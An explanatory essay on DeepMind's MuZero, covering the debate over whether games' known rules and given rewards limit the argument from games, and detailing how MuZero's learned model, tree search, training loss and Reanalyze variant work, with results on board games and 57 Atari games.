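# MuZero: superhuman play without given rules but with a given reward

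## The argument from games and the objection that games have known rules

DeepMind first described MuZero in 2019 and published it in *Nature* in December 2020. The program matches DeepMind's earlier AlphaZero, which was already superhuman, at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and it set a record on a standard set of 57 Atari video games. AlphaZero looked ahead by applying the rules of the game to imagined moves, while MuZero uses a model that it learned from play. Both programs still received the result of each game, a win or a score, from outside.

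MuZero is relevant to a broader argument about AI. Some researchers expect AI to surpass people in science or medicine partly because it has already surpassed them at Go and chess. A common objection is that games, unlike the world, have rules that a programmer can give to the machine.

### Reinforcement learning in a game of chess

MuZero and AlphaZero both use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and adjusts itself to obtain more of a number called the *reward*. In chess, a program that plays White is the *agent*. The *environment* is whatever receives the agent's moves and sends something back, here the software that keeps the board and produces Black's replies. The *state* is the current position, including facts that the pieces alone do not show, such as whether a king may still castle. An *action* is a move, and the environment's *dynamics* are how the state changes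 after each action. Along with the new position, the environment returns the reward, which is 0 after every move except the last, when it is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.

The agent's *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in a situation, say 70% for a knight move and 30% for a pawn move. The *value* of a position is the total future reward that the agent can expect from it. If White wins from some position half the time, draws 30% of the time and loses 20% of the time, its value is 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3. The agent works with an estimate of this value, which can be wrong. It may rate a lost position at +0.9, but it will still receive a reward of −1 when the game ends, and it learns from the difference. The −1 is an *externally fixed reward*, which means it is computed by a procedure that the agent did not choose and cannot alter.

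A learning program needs a large number of games. In *self-play*, the program generates them by playing both sides, so its opponent improves as fast as it does.

Chess programs have long paired a search function, which looks ahead, with an evaluation function, which scores the positions that the search arrives at. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces the pairing to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing and finds it again in Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Strong chess programs relied on features of the position that human experts had picked out by hand. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, put a neural network in their place and called the result AlphaZero. The network takes a position and returns a policy p and a value v. A Monte Carlo tree search then looks ahead by repeatedly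 extending the most promising lines of play and averaging the network's values for the positions at their ends. The moves that the search tried most often form an improved policy, π, and AlphaZero picks its actual move from π. When the game is over, the rules score the final position as z, which is +1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

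The first term shrinks as the predicted value approaches the actual result, and the second as the network's policy approaches the policy that the search found. The last term keeps the parameters small. Each round of training gives the next search a better network to start from. In *Simulation-based Search*, Silver and Barreto describe the general pattern as alternating between estimating how good the current policy is and using that estimate to form a better one. AlphaZero's own search produces one of its two training targets, π, and the other, z, is the scored result of the game.

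Starting from random play, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training on games generated by 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained program won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It beat the shogi champion Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

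### The argument from games

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. According to Plaat, experts had expected even grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away. AlphaGo had trained on past games, but AlphaZero learned without human games and after eight hours of training was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee.

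The *argument from games* generalises from this record. Since programs trained on wins and losses surpassed human players, it concludes, AI trained on outcomes can surpass human judgment elsewhere. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. Programs trained on wins and losses, without human examples, came to play better than the best human players.
2. They could do so because a win does not depend on anybody's opinion of the moves, so human judgment set no ceiling on what they learned.
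3. Tasks outside games also have outcomes on which one can train a machine.
4. The game programs needed nothing else that those tasks lack.
5. Therefore AI trained on outcomes can surpass human judgment in those tasks too.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the MuZero team, and Richard Sutton, co-author of a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, defend a recent version of the argument. They rely most on premise 2. Developers of language models often have experts judge an answer before anyone has seen its consequences. Silver and Sutton argue that a model trained on those judgments cannot find strategies that the experts fail to appreciate, and so it runs into "an impenetrable ceiling". For premise 3, they list many measurable outcomes, such as heart rate and sleep for a health assistant, exam results for a language tutor, and carbon dioxide levels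 for a scientific agent working on global warming.

They make a concession on premise 4, writing that agents of AlphaZero's kind "did not leap the gap" between simulation and reality. Half of their description of that gap is about reward. Simulation means closed problems with single, precisely defined rewards, and reality means open-ended problems with many rewards that seem ill-defined.

Their best example from outside games is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. This is good evidence that the method works beyond board games, but poor evidence for premise 4, since a formal proving system has rules as exact as those of chess.

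Investors have nonetheless backed the conclusion. Silver left DeepMind and launched Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build superintelligence by reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. When explaining reinforcement learning, Kahn notes in passing that the person who trains the model sets the reward.

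### The closed-rules objection

The *closed-rules objection* denies premise 4. Games have known, complete rules, the programs depended on them, and the world has nothing of the kind.

Gregory Stein, a robotics researcher, raised this objection in *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018), a few days after AlphaZero appeared in the journal *Science*. Stein points out that AlphaZero searches by simulating the game forward, which it can do because it has the exact position that will follow every move. A robot looking for the way out of an unfamiliar building lacks this information, so it cannot plan a precise path around obstacles it has not yet seen. Nor could it easily learn to predict what its camera will show, because the video-prediction programs of the time became inaccurate after a few frames. Even small errors accumulate over a long plan. If a model predicted each step correctly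 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all twenty steps of a plan right only about 36% of the time.

Go has many such conveniences. According to Silver and colleagues, its rules are the same everywhere on the board and unaffected by rotation or reflection, a move consists of placing one stone, and the result is a plain win or loss. Chess and shogi lack most of these. Pawns move only forward, castling differs between the two sides of the board, and games can end in draws. AlphaZero had mastered both games by 2017, so its success did not depend on the conveniences they lack. All three games share others. Grosse and Ba's *CSC421/2516 Lecture 22* lists full visibility of the state and moves that always have the same effect in the same position. The three games also have the exact simulator that Stein had in mind and an unambiguous final score.

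Gary Marcus, then at New York University, raised a related complaint in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He argued that DeepMind overstated its claims that AlphaGo's successors started from a blank slate, and he urged researchers to pay more attention to what is built into a system from the start. AlphaZero's designers acknowledged one built-in element when they said the program had no knowledge of the domain "except the game rules". The closed-rules objection holds that this exception covers most of the knowledge that matters.

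Stein thought the difficulty could be overcome. A robot with an abstract model could ignore the colour of the bathroom tiles and predict only that a bathroom is probably a dead end. It could then search over rooms and corridors much as AlphaZero searches over moves. But Stein thought AlphaZero could not learn to plan entirely in such abstractions. The goal in this example was clear, because the simulated robot just had to reach a point about 100 metres away.

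### Three meanings of "the rules"

A chess rulebook contains at least three kinds of rules, which the objection treats as one. The first kind describes the dynamics. For example, a capture removes the captured piece, and castling moves the king and a rook together. The second defines which moves are legal and when the game ends. The third sets the scoring: checkmate wins for the side that delivers it, and stalemate is a draw.

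The scoring rule in chess is separate from the rules that govern moves. If somebody reversed the scoring so that the checkmated player won, the same moves would be legal and games would end in the same positions, but AlphaZero, trained on the reversed scores, would learn to get its own king mated. A system could therefore know exactly how chess positions change without knowing that checkmating the opponent is the goal. A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an environment, likewise has one component that gives the next state and another that gives the reward.

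AlphaZero used all three parts of the rulebook. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced MuZero, identifies three uses of the rules in AlphaZero's search: computing the position after each imagined move, listing the moves available there, and recognising a finished game, when the true result replaced the network's estimate. In MuZero's search, the learned model replaces the rules for all three purposes. But AlphaZero also used the scoring rule outside the search, after each game of self-play, to obtain z. For MuZero, the paper treats a loss, draw or win as a reward of −1, 0 or +1 that the program observes at the last step.

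The AlphaZero paper describes the final score as coming from "the rules of the game", while the MuZero paper treats it as an observed reward and describes MuZero as playing "without any knowledge of the game rules". Both descriptions are correct as each paper uses the words, but the second is correct only if "rules" excludes the rule that determines who has won.

### What DeepMind claimed in 2020

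DeepMind's researchers accepted that the objection about known rules applied to their earlier work. "We achieved reward maximization," Silver says in SciLogs' *How an algorithm became superhuman at Go*, but only by starting with a significant piece of knowledge, the rules. The 2019 MuZero paper also acknowledges that depending on known rules or an accurate simulator had prevented planning programs from being used in robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants.

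In *MuZero*, the announcement that accompanied the *Nature* paper, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) presented the program as an answer to the objection that games have known rules. They wrote that it masters its games "without needing to be told the rules" and suggested that its methods might open the way to "messy real-world environments". A chart in the announcement compares four generations of DeepMind programs by the knowledge people had to supply. Human data, domain knowledge and known rules drop out one after another until MuZero needs none of them, but the chart has no entry for reward.

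Silver put the point more broadly in the BBC's *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube*. He said that the real world is messy and "no-one gives us a rulebook for how it works", yet people still manage to plan. MuZero, he said, could "start from nothing" and discover the rules of the world by trial and error. He told Fortune (2020) that the learned model was an "internal fiction", which need not be accurate or complete so long as it is useful for play. This comes close to the abstract planning that Stein had thought beyond AlphaZero. But "start from nothing" is an overstatement, because although MuZero had no description of the dynamics at the start, the environment reported the result or the points in every game it trained on.

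One can read this achievement in two ways. On the first, MuZero removes the closed-rules objection. Critics said superhuman planning needs exact dynamics supplied in advance, but MuZero planned just as well with dynamics it had learned. Premise 4 loses its best-known counterexample, and the difference between chess and the world becomes a practical matter of how much experience a program needs and how well it can learn from it. Stein's robot fits this reading because anyone can check whether it has reached its destination.

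On the second reading, MuZero shifts the objection from the rules to the reward, so it now applies to premise 3. A chess environment reports the correct result of every game with almost no computation. A health assistant can measure heart rate and sleep, and with enough data it might learn how both respond to its advice, but no measurement can determine how much sleep is worth giving up for a lower heart rate. Somebody has to decide that, so choosing what to reward requires the human judgment that the argument from games was supposed to make unnecessary. The two readings agree about everything MuZero did but disagree about what would happen to a program like it if nobody supplied the score.

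## How MuZero plans with a model it has learned

MuZero's search uses a neural network, trained from scratch, wherever AlphaZero's search used the rules. It therefore works with predictions instead of facts, and much of the algorithm exists to make those predictions good enough to plan with.

### What replaces the rules in the search

AlphaZero used a simulator to update the board after each imagined move, but MuZero searches without one. It represents each situation by a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that need not resemble the board or the screen. A learned function takes a hidden state and a proposed action and returns the next hidden state. To look several moves ahead, MuZero applies this function repeatedly, feeding each output back in with the next proposed action.

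The simulator also listed the legal moves at every position in AlphaZero's search, and AlphaZero considered only those. Schrittwieser and colleagues give MuZero such a list only for the position on the board. At imagined positions, the search may try any action in the game. The pseudocode that DeepMind released with the paper, which the GitHub user ipsec reposted as *MuZero pseudocode*, allows for 4,672 actions in chess, of which only a few dozen are legal in a typical position. In practice the search spends little effort on illegal moves, because the policy network trains on games that contain only legal ones and quickly learns to give the rest almost no probability.

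AlphaZero's search stopped at checkmate, but MuZero's does not test whether an imagined game is over, so it can continue into positions that could never arise. Schrittwieser and colleagues handle this by treating the end of a game, during training, as a state that no further action can change. The network should then keep predicting the same value however far the search continues past the end.

### The representation, dynamics and prediction functions

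MuZero's network has three parts. The *representation function*, h, turns real observations into the first hidden state:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

Here oₜ is the latest observation, and t counts real moves. In Go and shogi, the input covers the last eight board positions. In chess it covers the last hundred, so that the network can predict draws correctly. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, and eight positions would not show how close the game is to that limit. For an Atari game, the input is the last 32 colour screens and the last 32 actions. The actions are included because pressing a button does not always change the picture. These inputs make up about 1.2 million numbers, which h reduces to 9,216.

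The *dynamics function*, g, takes one imagined step:

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

The superscript k is the number of imagined steps from the present, not an exponent. Given a hidden state and an action, g returns the next hidden state and the predicted reward for that step, such as the points an Atari player would score. It always returns the same output for the same input, so it cannot represent the roll of a die as six separate possibilities. Schrittwieser and colleagues left games of chance to future work.

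The *prediction function*, f, does the job of AlphaZero's network, except that its input is a hidden state:

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

As in AlphaZero, p is the policy and v is the value.

Suppose MuZero is evaluating a knight move followed by a pawn move from the opponent. It uses h to compute s⁰ from the real board. It applies g to s⁰ and the knight move to get s¹, then to s¹ and the pawn move to get s². Then f gives the policy and value at s². MuZero does not compute the board position that either move would produce.

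Most earlier programs that learned a model of Atari games tried to predict the screen, which uses most of the network's capacity on details that don't affect the choice of action. In DeepMind's announcement, Schrittwieser and colleagues compare the problem to deciding whether to take an umbrella, where it helps to know that an umbrella will keep you dry but not to predict the pattern of the raindrops. Two earlier designs already did not predict observations. In *The Predictron* (2016), Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues trained an abstract model so that the rewards and values it accumulated over imagined steps matched the true value, but the model had no actions to choose between. *Value Prediction Network* (2017), by Junhyuk Oh, Satinder Singh and Honglak Lee, added actions and a simple lookahead search, but no predicted policy to guide the search.

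### Selecting which line to extend

Before each move, MuZero runs 800 simulations in a board game or 50 in an Atari game. A simulation is one trip down the tree of imagined actions, and it normally adds one new state to the tree. *MuZero Intuition* (Schrittwieser, 2020) traces the name "Monte Carlo tree search" to older Go programs that judged a position by playing random moves to the end of the game. MuZero's simulations involve no random play, because its network estimates the value instead.

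For each action a that it might take from a state s, the search stores the number of visits so far, N(s, a); the average value found by taking the action, Q(s, a); and the prior, P(s, a), which is the probability the policy initially gave the action. It also stores the reward and next hidden state that g predicted, so MuZero does not have to compute them again.

Each simulation starts at the root, which is the hidden state of the real current position. At every state on the way down, the search takes the action with the highest score:

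score(a) = Q(s, a) + P(s, a) · √M / (1 + N(s, a)) · [c₁ + log((M + c₂ + 1) / c₂)]

M is the total number of visits to all actions available from s, and the constants are c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652. MuZero rescales the value Q to lie between 0 and 1. The rest of the formula is a bonus, which is larger for actions with a high policy probability and few visits. An action's bonus shrinks as the search visits that action and grows slowly as the search visits the alternatives.

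Take a state with two actions. Action a has a prior of 0.6, a rescaled value of 0.4 and 2 visits. Action b has a prior of 0.4, a rescaled value of 0.7 and 1 visit. The total M is 3, and its square root is about 1.73, so the scores are:

a: 0.4 + 0.6 × 1.73 / 3 × 1.25 ≈ 0.83

b: 0.7 + 0.4 × 1.73 / 2 × 1.25 ≈ 1.13

The search chooses b. The two bonuses happen to be equal, at about 0.43, because a's higher prior exactly offsets its extra visit, so b's higher value decides the choice. If neither value changed, the search would choose b three times in a row, and by then a's bonus would have grown enough for the search to return to a. This keeps MuZero from ruling out a good move because of one poor early estimate.

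The logarithm has little effect in searches of this length. With three visits it adds 0.0002 to c₁, and after 800 visits it raises the bracket from 1.25 to only about 1.29. In a search of many thousands of simulations, it would give rarely visited actions a somewhat larger bonus.

### Putting values on a common scale

AlphaZero did not need to rescale its values, because every board game ended in a win, a draw or a loss. Atari scores have no such common range. In a game that pays thousands of points, an unscaled value would swamp the bonus, and the search would keep returning to whichever action looked best first. One could divide by the highest score possible in each game, but somebody would then have to tell MuZero what that score was. Schrittwieser and colleagues avoid this by using the lowest and highest values found so far in the current search:

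rescaled Q = (Q − Qmin) / (Qmax − Qmin)

Suppose the two actions above are part of a larger search tree for an Atari game, and values in the tree range from 200 to 1,200 points. If a has an average value of 600 points, its rescaled value is (600 − 200) / (1,200 − 200) = 0.4. If b has an average value of 900 points, its rescaled value is 0.7. Multiplying every score in the game by ten would leave both rescaled values unchanged.

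Rescaling lets MuZero use the same constants in a game where scores reach 20 points and in one where they reach a million. The rescaled values are relative to the other possibilities in the search tree, so a value of 1 marks the best option found so far, even though that option may still be poor.

### Adding a new state and passing its value back

Selection continues until it reaches an action that the search has not yet tried from that state. The search then calls g once to get the predicted reward and the new hidden state, and f once to get that state's policy and value. It expands the tree by adding the new state, and each action from that state starts with no visits and the prior that f gave it. Since each simulation calls each function at most once, the search takes roughly as much computation as AlphaZero's.

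The new information now has to travel back up the path. Schrittwieser and colleagues call this step the backup. If the simulation ended l steps below the root, the backup calculates, for each state k steps below the root, the total reward that the line promises from there on:

Gᵏ = rᵏ⁺¹ + γ·rᵏ⁺² + … + γˡ⁻ᵏ·vˡ

The sum contains the predicted rewards along the rest of the path and the predicted value of the new state at its end. The discount γ makes later rewards count for slightly less. Superscripts on γ are ordinary powers. In Atari γ is 0.997, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 74% of its full value. For each state on the path, MuZero keeps a running average of the sums from all the paths that have passed through it.

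To continue the example, suppose that b leads to a state x. The model predicts 100 points for taking b, and the search valued x at 800 on its only earlier visit, for the total of 900 points above. The search now returns to x and tries an action c for the first time. The dynamics function predicts 200 points for c, and the prediction function values the new state at 900. If we ignore the discount for simplicity, the new estimate from x onward is 200 + 900 = 1,100 points. This raises the average for x from 800 to (800 + 1,100) / 2 = 950, and the value of b from 900 to 100 + 950 = 1,050.

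On the 0-to-1 scale, b now has a value of 0.85. Two of the four visits so far went to b, so its score is 0.85 + 0.33 = 1.18. The score of a has also risen, from 0.83 to 0.90, although the search produced no new information about it. The next simulation that reaches this state will therefore choose b again. The backup continues up to the root, adding the 100 points for b and any rewards on earlier steps.

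In chess, Go and shogi, there are no rewards to add along the way and γ is 1, so the backup uses only the value of the new state. The tree contains the moves of both players, and a position that is good for White is equally bad for Black. In ipsec's copy of the pseudocode, the backup reverses the sign of the value wherever the other player is to move, which lets the same selection formula pick strong moves for both sides. For example, if the new state is worth +0.6 to White, it counts as −0.6 at every position on the path where Black is to move.

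### From the search to a real move

After the simulations, MuZero turns the visit counts at the root into the search policy π. If 480 of 800 simulations began with the same knight move, π gives that move a probability of 0.6. Visit counts are more reliable than average values because one optimistic estimate can give a rarely tried move a high average, but the search visits a move many times only if it keeps scoring well. The search also produces a value for the root, ν, which averages the values found below it.

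During training, MuZero does not always play the most visited move, because it would then see too little variety. In board games the pseudocode draws the first 30 moves at random in proportion to their visits and plays the most visited move after that. In Atari, MuZero draws its actions at random throughout, with probabilities that depend on a temperature T:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/T) / Σ N(b)^(1/T)

T is 1 for the first half of training, 0.5 for the next quarter and 0.25 for the last. If one action has 30 visits and the only other action has 20, MuZero chooses the first 60% of the time at T = 1 and about 84% of the time at T = 0.25. It also adds variety by mixing random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of 25%, so that the search sometimes explores moves to which the policy gave little probability.

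The real environment then carries out the chosen action and returns a new observation and a reward. MuZero discards the imagined future states and computes a new root from the new observation. Errors in g can accumulate along an imagined line, but they do not carry over from one real move to the next.

### How MuZero trains the model

MuZero stores its games in a buffer, which for board games holds the most recent million. For each position, the buffer records the observation, the action taken, the reward received, and the search results π and ν. One set of machines generates games through self-play with the latest version of the network while another trains the network on the stored games. The self-play machines load a new version every thousand training steps.

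To train on move 20 of a stored chess game, for example, MuZero first uses the representation function to encode the position, including its history. The dynamics function then applies the next five moves that the players actually made, one after another. This gives six hidden states, one for the position at move 20 and one after each of the five moves. For each hidden state, the prediction function f predicts a policy and a value, which MuZero compares with the record of the corresponding real position. The network does not see the board again after move 20, so to predict the winner and the favoured moves five steps later, it has to carry forward in the hidden state whatever matters about how those moves changed the position.

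Schrittwieser and colleagues call this unrolling the model, and they use K = 5 imagined steps in all their experiments. Training adjusts the parameters θ of all three functions together to reduce a single loss:

l(θ) = Σ lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) + Σ lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + Σ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + c‖θ‖²

The first two sums run from k = 0 to K and the third from k = 1 to K. Each compares a prediction with a target: the policy p with the search policy π, the value v with a value target z, and the reward r with the observed reward u. The last term comes from AlphaZero. The reward sum starts at 1 because no action has been taken at k = 0. The 2019 version of the paper started all three sums at 0, and the *Nature* version corrected this. With K = 0 and no reward term, the loss is the same as AlphaZero's.

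The targets depend on the kind of game:

| Prediction | Target in chess, Go and shogi | Target in Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Policy p | Share of search visits for each move | Share of search visits for each action |
| Value v | Final result: −1, 0 or +1 | Next ten observed rewards plus the search's value for the state after them |
| Reward r | None | Observed reward for the step |

In board games, the only reward comes at the end, and the value already predicts it, so Schrittwieser and colleagues set the reward loss to zero. Every position in a won game has a value target of +1 for the winner, even those where the winner was behind. Averaged over many games, these targets estimate how often similar positions lead to a win.

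Atari games last too long for this to work well. A single game can run for 30 minutes, or 108,000 frames, and the final score says little about an action taken near the beginning. MuZero instead adds up the rewards over the next n = 10 steps and uses the search's own estimate for everything after that:

zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γ·uₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹·uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿ·νₜ₊ₙ

Suppose the player scores 10 points on the third step and 10 on the eighth, and the search after the tenth step estimates that another 500 will follow. With γ = 0.997, the target is about 9.9 + 9.8 + 485.2, or 505. About 20 of those points came from the environment, and the rest is MuZero's own estimate. MuZero learned to make that estimate from targets of the same kind, so actual scores later in the game influence it indirectly.

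The wide range of Atari scores causes trouble in training as well as in the search. In a comment below *MuZero Intuition*, Schrittwieser says that a Pong player can score at most 21 points, while a game of Atlantis can bring more than a million. If training used a squared error, the large scores would produce enormous adjustments to the network. MuZero therefore compresses each positive target x to √(x + 1) − 1 + 0.001x, which turns 10,000 points into about 109. It then spreads the result over the two nearest whole numbers on a scale from −300 to 300. A compressed target of 3.7, for example, becomes a weight of 0.3 on 3 and 0.7 on 4. The network learns to predict these weights as it would in a classification task, and MuZero converts the prediction back into points for the search.

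In training, the loss at each of the five imagined steps has one fifth of the weight of the loss at the real position, so together they count as much as the real one. MuZero draws its training positions uniformly in board games, but in Atari it more often samples positions where the search's value differed more from the value target.

The loss does not compare hidden states with real boards or screens. An error in the value predicted five steps ahead produces corrections to f, to each of the five applications of g, and to h. Training keeps whatever information in the hidden state helps with the three predictions, and the loss does not reward keeping anything else. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can invent "any dynamics that lead to accurate planning".

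### Why a network can learn from its own search

MuZero trains its policy on the results of a search that relies on the same policy. A reader of *MuZero Intuition* raised this apparent circularity, asking whether both sides of the policy loss came from the network. Schrittwieser agreed that they did, but said the search produces a better policy than the one it started from because it combines many value estimates.

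*EfficientZero*, an online essay about a later program built on MuZero, gives a simple example. Suppose an untrained network assigns equal probability to going left and going right, but its dynamics function predicts a reward of +1,000 for left and −1,000 for right. These predictions are inconsistent, since the predicted rewards make left the better move. A search tries both actions and, because of the difference in reward, makes most of its visits to the left. Training then moves the policy toward that result, so the next search starts from a policy that already favours left.

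The essay points out that the search makes the predictions more consistent with one another but does not make them true. If the dynamics function swapped the two rewards, the search would favor going right, and the policy would be trained to do the same. Only the stored games can correct this error, because they record that the player who went right lost 1,000 points.

The same process gets MuZero started. In the pseudocode, the first network gives every action the same probability and predicts a value and reward of zero everywhere, so the first games are close to random. From their results, the value function learns to tell positions that led to wins from those that led to losses. The search can then favor the better positions, and the policy learns from the search. Training on the new, better-played games changes the values again, because a position's value depends on how well the players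 will play from it.

### Searching old games again

A stored game contains the search results from the network that played it. If MuZero trains on the game again much later, those results are out of date, because the current network would search the same positions better. Schrittwieser and colleagues built a variant called MuZero Reanalyze, which uses the latest network to run new searches on the observations from old games and trains on the results.

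An early version of MuZero might reach a junction in Ms. Pac-Man, spend 30 of its 50 simulations on turning left, and turn left into a ghost. The policy target for left would then be 0.6. If a later network searches from the same screen and spends 45 of 50 simulations on turning right, the target for right becomes 0.9, and MuZero can learn from this new target without playing another frame. The recorded observations, actions and rewards stay the same, because changing them would require returning to that moment in the game and playing on from it.

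This makes Reanalyze useful when experience is scarce but computation is plentiful. The paper reports that the fresh policy served as the target in 80% of training updates. According to DeepMind's announcement, Reanalyze used its model to re-plan past episodes 90% of the time, which may be a slightly different measure. Reanalyze also draws each stored state for training twenty times as often as ordinary MuZero. To keep the value function from fitting the same few games too closely, Schrittwieser and colleagues cut the weight of the value loss to a quarter. They also took the estimate at the end of the value target from a separate copy of the network that changes more slowly.

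In DeepMind's implementation, each machine that generates games decides at the start of an episode whether to play a new game or rerun the search on an old one. Both produce records in the same format, and the training process handles them the same way.

New searches cannot fully correct the value targets, because the targets include rewards from the recorded game. In the Ms. Pac-Man example, the current network would have turned right at the junction and scored more, but the junction's value target still includes the rewards of the player who went another way and ran into a ghost. Reanalyze limits the influence of old mistakes by counting five recorded rewards instead of ten before it switches to the network's estimate. According to *EfficientZero*, the later program counts fewer recorded rewards the older the game is.

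## How well MuZero plays

MuZero played chess and shogi as well as AlphaZero and Go slightly better, and its average scores on the 57 Atari games were the highest achieved until then. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero from scratch on each game for a million training steps. They used 1,000 of Google's chips for self-play and 16 for training the network on each board game, and 32 for self-play and 8 for training on each Atari game.

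### Matches against AlphaZero

The board-game results are Elo ratings, which convert the difference between two players' ratings into a probability of winning:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of b − rating of a) / 400))

Players with equal Elo ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a 100-point lead raises the stronger player's chance to 64%. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran tournaments between versions of MuZero from different stages of training and a baseline program whose published rating fixed the scale. They say the ratings come from games against AlphaZero, with both sides using 800 simulations per move. An appendix lists the baseline players as Stockfish, Elmo or AlphaZero, so part of the comparison with AlphaZero in chess and shogi may have been indirect, based on games against Stockfish and Elmo. The paper reports no games against people, and MuZero is considered superhuman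 at board games because it is as strong as AlphaZero.

MuZero also used less computation for each position it examined. Both networks consist mainly of residual blocks, groups of layers that each adjust their input slightly. AlphaZero passed every position through 20 blocks and MuZero through 16. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero made up for this in Go by reusing earlier computation. AlphaZero's network starts again from the board at every position, but MuZero computes each hidden state from the previous one, so a state five moves into its search has been through 96 blocks, 16 for the real position and 16 for each move.

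Another experiment in Go addresses Stein's worry that small errors accumulate over a long plan. In training, a search took about 0.1 seconds. Schrittwieser and colleagues then gave the finished programs up to 10 seconds per move, enough for about 80,000 simulations at the same speed. MuZero kept pace with AlphaZero across the whole range of search times, even though it had practised predicting only five steps ahead.

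### The cost of learning the rules

These matches can't show how much having to learn the rules weakens MuZero, because the two programs had different networks and DeepMind trained them separately. In *MiniZero*, Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023) made a more controlled comparison on two smaller games, 9×9 Go and Othello. They trained both algorithms in the same software, each with 600,000 games of self-play, 60,000 training steps and 200 simulations per move. Every 3,000 steps, they tested each program in 200 games against a fixed opponent.

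MuZero and AlphaZero were about equally strong in Go, but AlphaZero was clearly stronger in Othello. Wu and colleagues think this may be because a move in Othello can flip pieces all over the board, which makes the next position harder to predict. If so, the disadvantage of having to learn the rules has little to do with how complicated they are to write down, since Othello's rules fit in a paragraph.

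They also tested variants of AlphaZero and MuZero designed to learn from very short searches. With 16 simulations per move in training, the MuZero variant played Go better than the AlphaZero variant. With only two simulations, it was the weakest of the six programs they trained, perhaps because such short searches gave it too little to learn the dynamics from. In Othello, the AlphaZero variant was generally stronger.

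Wu and colleagues trained each program once, so some of the differences could be luck. MuZero also needed more computation for the same number of games, because it had a representation function and a dynamics function to train and run. With the number of games fixed, MuZero lost no measurable strength in small-board Go but a substantial amount in Othello. We can't tell how much extra computing time would close that gap, because the one experiment with equal training time included only versions of AlphaZero.

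### Scores on 57 Atari games

To compare results across Atari games, researchers convert points to a *human-normalised score*:

score = (agent − random play) / (human tester − random play)

Scores are normalized so that random play gets 0% and the human tester gets 100%. In Ms. Pac-Man, random play earned about 307 points, the tester 6,952 and MuZero 243,401, so MuZero's normalized score is 3,659%.

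Schrittwieser and colleagues averaged scores over 1,000 episodes of each game and limited each episode to 30 minutes. The Atari simulator always responds the same way to the same sequence of button presses, so a program could do well by memorising a good sequence. To make this harder, they began each episode with a random number of steps, up to 30, in which the player did nothing.

The table compares MuZero with earlier programs, all of them *model-free*, meaning they learn which actions are good without learning to predict the consequences.

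| Program | Frames per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| Ape-X | 22.8 billion | 434% | 1,696% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | not given |
| Rainbow | 200 million | 231% | not given |
| IMPALA | 200 million | 192% | 958% |

MuZero's median score was only slightly higher than that of R2D2, the previous record holder, but it beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games with about half as many frames. Its advantage was larger when experience was limited. With 200 million frames, Reanalyze had a median 300 percentage points above that of LASER, the best earlier program at that number of frames. At 60 frames per second, a person would need 39 days of continuous play to get through 200 million frames, and more than ten years for 20 billion.

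The mean depends heavily on a few games. MuZero scored 28,487% in Time Pilot, 27,665% in Assault and 25,083% in Krull, and these three games account for more than a quarter of the mean. In Time Pilot, the tester scored 5,229 points and random play 3,568. Dividing by such a small difference gives a very large percentage for MuZero's 476,764 points. The median is less sensitive to this because it is the score in the middle game of the 57, River Raid.

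### How much search helps in Atari

Longer searches helped far less in Atari than in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the Atari networks with 50 simulations per search, then tested them with different numbers. Scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and eventually fell a little. MuZero still played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network without looking ahead.

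"Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model" offers two explanations for why more search helps less in Atari than in Go. The model is probably less accurate in Atari, so looking further ahead adds less reliable information. The policy network is also trained to imitate the results of searches, and by the end of training it may choose good actions without one.

The second explanation fits an experiment in Ms. Pac-Man that kept the network the same size but removed search from both training and play. This version learned the value of each action directly, as R2D2 does. It matched R2D2's results but learned more slowly than MuZero and finished with a much lower score. Search during training therefore made a large difference in this game, even though a trained network needed little search during play. MuZero learned a reasonable policy with as few as six simulations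 per move, too few to try each of the game's eight actions once.

Wu and colleagues found games in which more search lowered the score. In Gravitar, where the player flies a spaceship between planets with different missions, a MuZero variant trained with two simulations per move scored 2,184 points, while ordinary MuZero with 50 scored 1,139. Giving the variant 50 simulations did not help. Wu and colleagues suspect that the game changes too unpredictably for the model to learn well, so deeper searches rely on situations that would never occur.

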